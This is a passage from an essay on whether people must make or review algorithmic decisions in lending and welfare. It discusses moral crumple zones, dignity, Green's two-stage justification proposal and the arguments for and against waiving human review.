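Adding an officer can even weaken accountability. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame the nearest human operator for failures she had little power to prevent. The operator protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators thought there was too much cooling water, so they shut off pumps that were sending it to the reactor, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the relevant tank, and the gauge they used instead gave a misleading reading. A filter that clogged that morning had caused trouble for weeks, but managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Newspapers still blamed "human error".

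The operators did make mistakes, which Elish does not deny, but she argues that others had more control over the conditions that led to them. Her cases are accidents in which operators had minutes to react, while a loan officer usually has more time. However, if the bank gives the officer 40 seconds per file and hides the credit bureau's data from her, the officer is in much the same position as those operators when a refused applicant sues.

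Green gives the example of police in Detroit, who arrested the wrong man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief said that the technology had not failed and blamed "a horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The detective should have investigated properly, but the department had chosen to use a system that its own chief had said was wrong 96% of the time.

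Green adds that an organisation can promote an algorithm's strengths, then point to the human's role when people object to the algorithm. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that influenced what help job seekers received. When the public criticised it, the service said it was only a "second opinion" for staff to review.

A rule could reduce this risk by making the organisation liable for a wrong decision unless it can show that the decision-maker had the time, evidence and authority to decide correctly. The decision-maker would still be responsible for carelessness or prejudice, but not for missing a debt that the bank never let her see.

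### Dignity

The last argument for insisting on a human is that being judged by a machine is degrading. German constitutional law, for instance, forbids the state from treating people as mere objects. Green cites research in which people found algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising.

Huq thinks "dignity" is too vague to settle much, and notes that US Supreme Court justices have used the word in five different senses. He also doubts that people always keep more of their dignity when they deal with a human. A welfare claimant may have to describe her debts and divorce to a rushed stranger who visibly dislikes her. Some people find it easier to talk to a therapy chatbot because they do not feel judged.

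Preferences may also change. Huq suggests that what strikes us as cold may seem normal to our children. If dignity depends on how people feel about machines, a requirement based on dignity could lose its justification within a generation.

Someone who loses her income should be able to explain why the decision is wrong, and whoever decides should take her reasons seriously. This part of the argument does not depend on feelings. A model can now reply politely and relevantly to anything she writes, but such a reply does not show that her reasons could have changed the outcome, nor does a nod from an official who then follows the model's recommendation.

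People differ in whether they want to deal with a person, so dignity seems to support offering a human decision-maker more than requiring one in every case. A claimant who wants to explain herself to a person should be able to do so before an adverse decision takes effect, and one who prefers software should not have to deal with a person. Dignity gives almost no reason to require human review of approvals. If dignity depends on being heard, an appeal months later is a poor substitute for that earlier conversation, because by then the agency has already treated the claimant as a case to process.

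### Making the institution justify the system first

Green proposes requiring government agencies to justify an algorithm in two stages before using it. He accepts neither blanket human oversight nor Huq's confidence in better machines.

In the first stage, the agency would explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, whether the algorithm is suitable would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if it is open to inspection and rigorous tests have shown that it is accurate and fair enough for the stakes.

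| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | Mostly or only people decide |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people decide | Only people decide |

For decisions labelled "mostly or only people" in the table, an algorithm may assist people if rigorous research shows that it helps. An agency that wants staff to oversee an algorithm must also show that they can do so. It would test the arrangement first with members of the public, then with the professionals who would use it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. None of the 41 policies that Green surveyed required such tests before an algorithm came into use.

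In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can reject the plan. Green's model for this is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

Michigan's fraud system would probably have failed the first stage of Green's plan, so the state would not have used it. Deciding whether someone lied takes judgement, and a trial on a few hundred old cases should have revealed how often the software was wrong. If the state had relied on an official to check the software's findings instead, the official might have missed many of those errors.

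Green and Huq agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both would let a reliable system make routine decisions, and both think that adding a person can disguise a bad system. They differ mainly over who should act. Huq would give people a right to a good system, while Green would make the agency prove beforehand that it has one.

Green's plan also has gaps. It covers only government, and a private lender has no city council to ask for approval. Under the plan, approval applies to a system as a whole rather than to each decision, so if an approved system confused someone with another person, she would still need a way to get her case corrected.

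### Three reasons to refuse a waiver

Even if a person should make certain decisions, someone might be allowed to waive that requirement. The affected person might consent to a decision by software, a regulator might exempt an organisation, or the law might contain an exception. The three main arguments against allowing waivers are each weak in some cases.

If a claimant has a right to a human decision, an agency cannot take it away because software is cheaper, just as it could not skip trials to save money. This argument rules out most waivers that regulators might grant on cost alone. But it applies only where the right exists, and the four replies support such a right much more strongly for refusals that need judgement than for routine approvals. It also gives little reason to stop a claimant from waiving the right herself, since people may waive many of their rights.

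It also doesn't address burdens on other people. Huq notes that enforcing one person's rights often burdens others. If a full human decision on one claim makes 20 other claimants wait an extra week for food, the agency is weighing one person's claim against 20 others, rather than a right against savings.

**Consent is weak between unequal parties.** A job applicant who refuses to let software decide may reasonably fear that the employer will drop her application. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, argue that take-it-or-leave-it terms weaken consent, and they want firm limits on high-stakes automation that apply even when people have nominally consented. Huq cites privacy research in which people accepted small immediate rewards at the risk of a permanent loss later. An applicant offered an instant answer might make a similar trade.

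This ground does not apply to a waiver that a regulator grants or a legislature writes into law, because neither depends on the person's consent. It is also weaker when people can refuse a waiver without being worse off. Suppose a bank offers the €8,000 applicant a decision by software today or by an officer tomorrow, on the same terms. She might choose software because she has met prejudiced bank staff before, and it would be odd to overrule her for her own protection. If the officer's decision costs €50 or takes three weeks, people who are short of money will accept the software's decision even if they would prefer the officer's. A trade union can bargain on more equal terms than a single worker, which may be why California lets unions, but not individual employees, waive the protection of SB 947.

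**The organisation keeps the savings from removing human review, while the affected person suffers most of the harm from a wrong decision.** A bank that stops using loan officers might save €7 per refusal. If a refusal is wrong, the bank loses the interest on one loan, but the applicant may lose the car she needs to get to work. The bank is therefore a poor judge of whether the saving is worth the risk. This reason for requiring a human applies to every kind of waiver, including those an agency grants itself.

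This objection is weaker for approvals, because a bank that wrongly approves a loan bears much of the loss, although a borrower who cannot repay suffers too. It also depends on the system making harmful errors more often than people would. If software wrongly refuses 100 applicants and officers would have wrongly refused 150, applicants as a group gain from waiving the human decision, even if the bank keeps every euro it saves. The bank could also answer the objection by compensating people for wrong refusals, without employing any loan officers.

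The savings can also benefit people outside the organisation. A benefits office that moves staff from routine claims to difficult ones may pay other claimants sooner. All three grounds are weakest in a sudden surge of claims, when hungry people are waiting and the office cannot train new staff in time. The office could still avoid automatic refusals by letting software approve the clear cases and making provisional payments to everyone else until an official reaches their claim. Claimants would then not go without money during the delay, but the office would have to write off some of the payments or ask people to repay money they had already spent.
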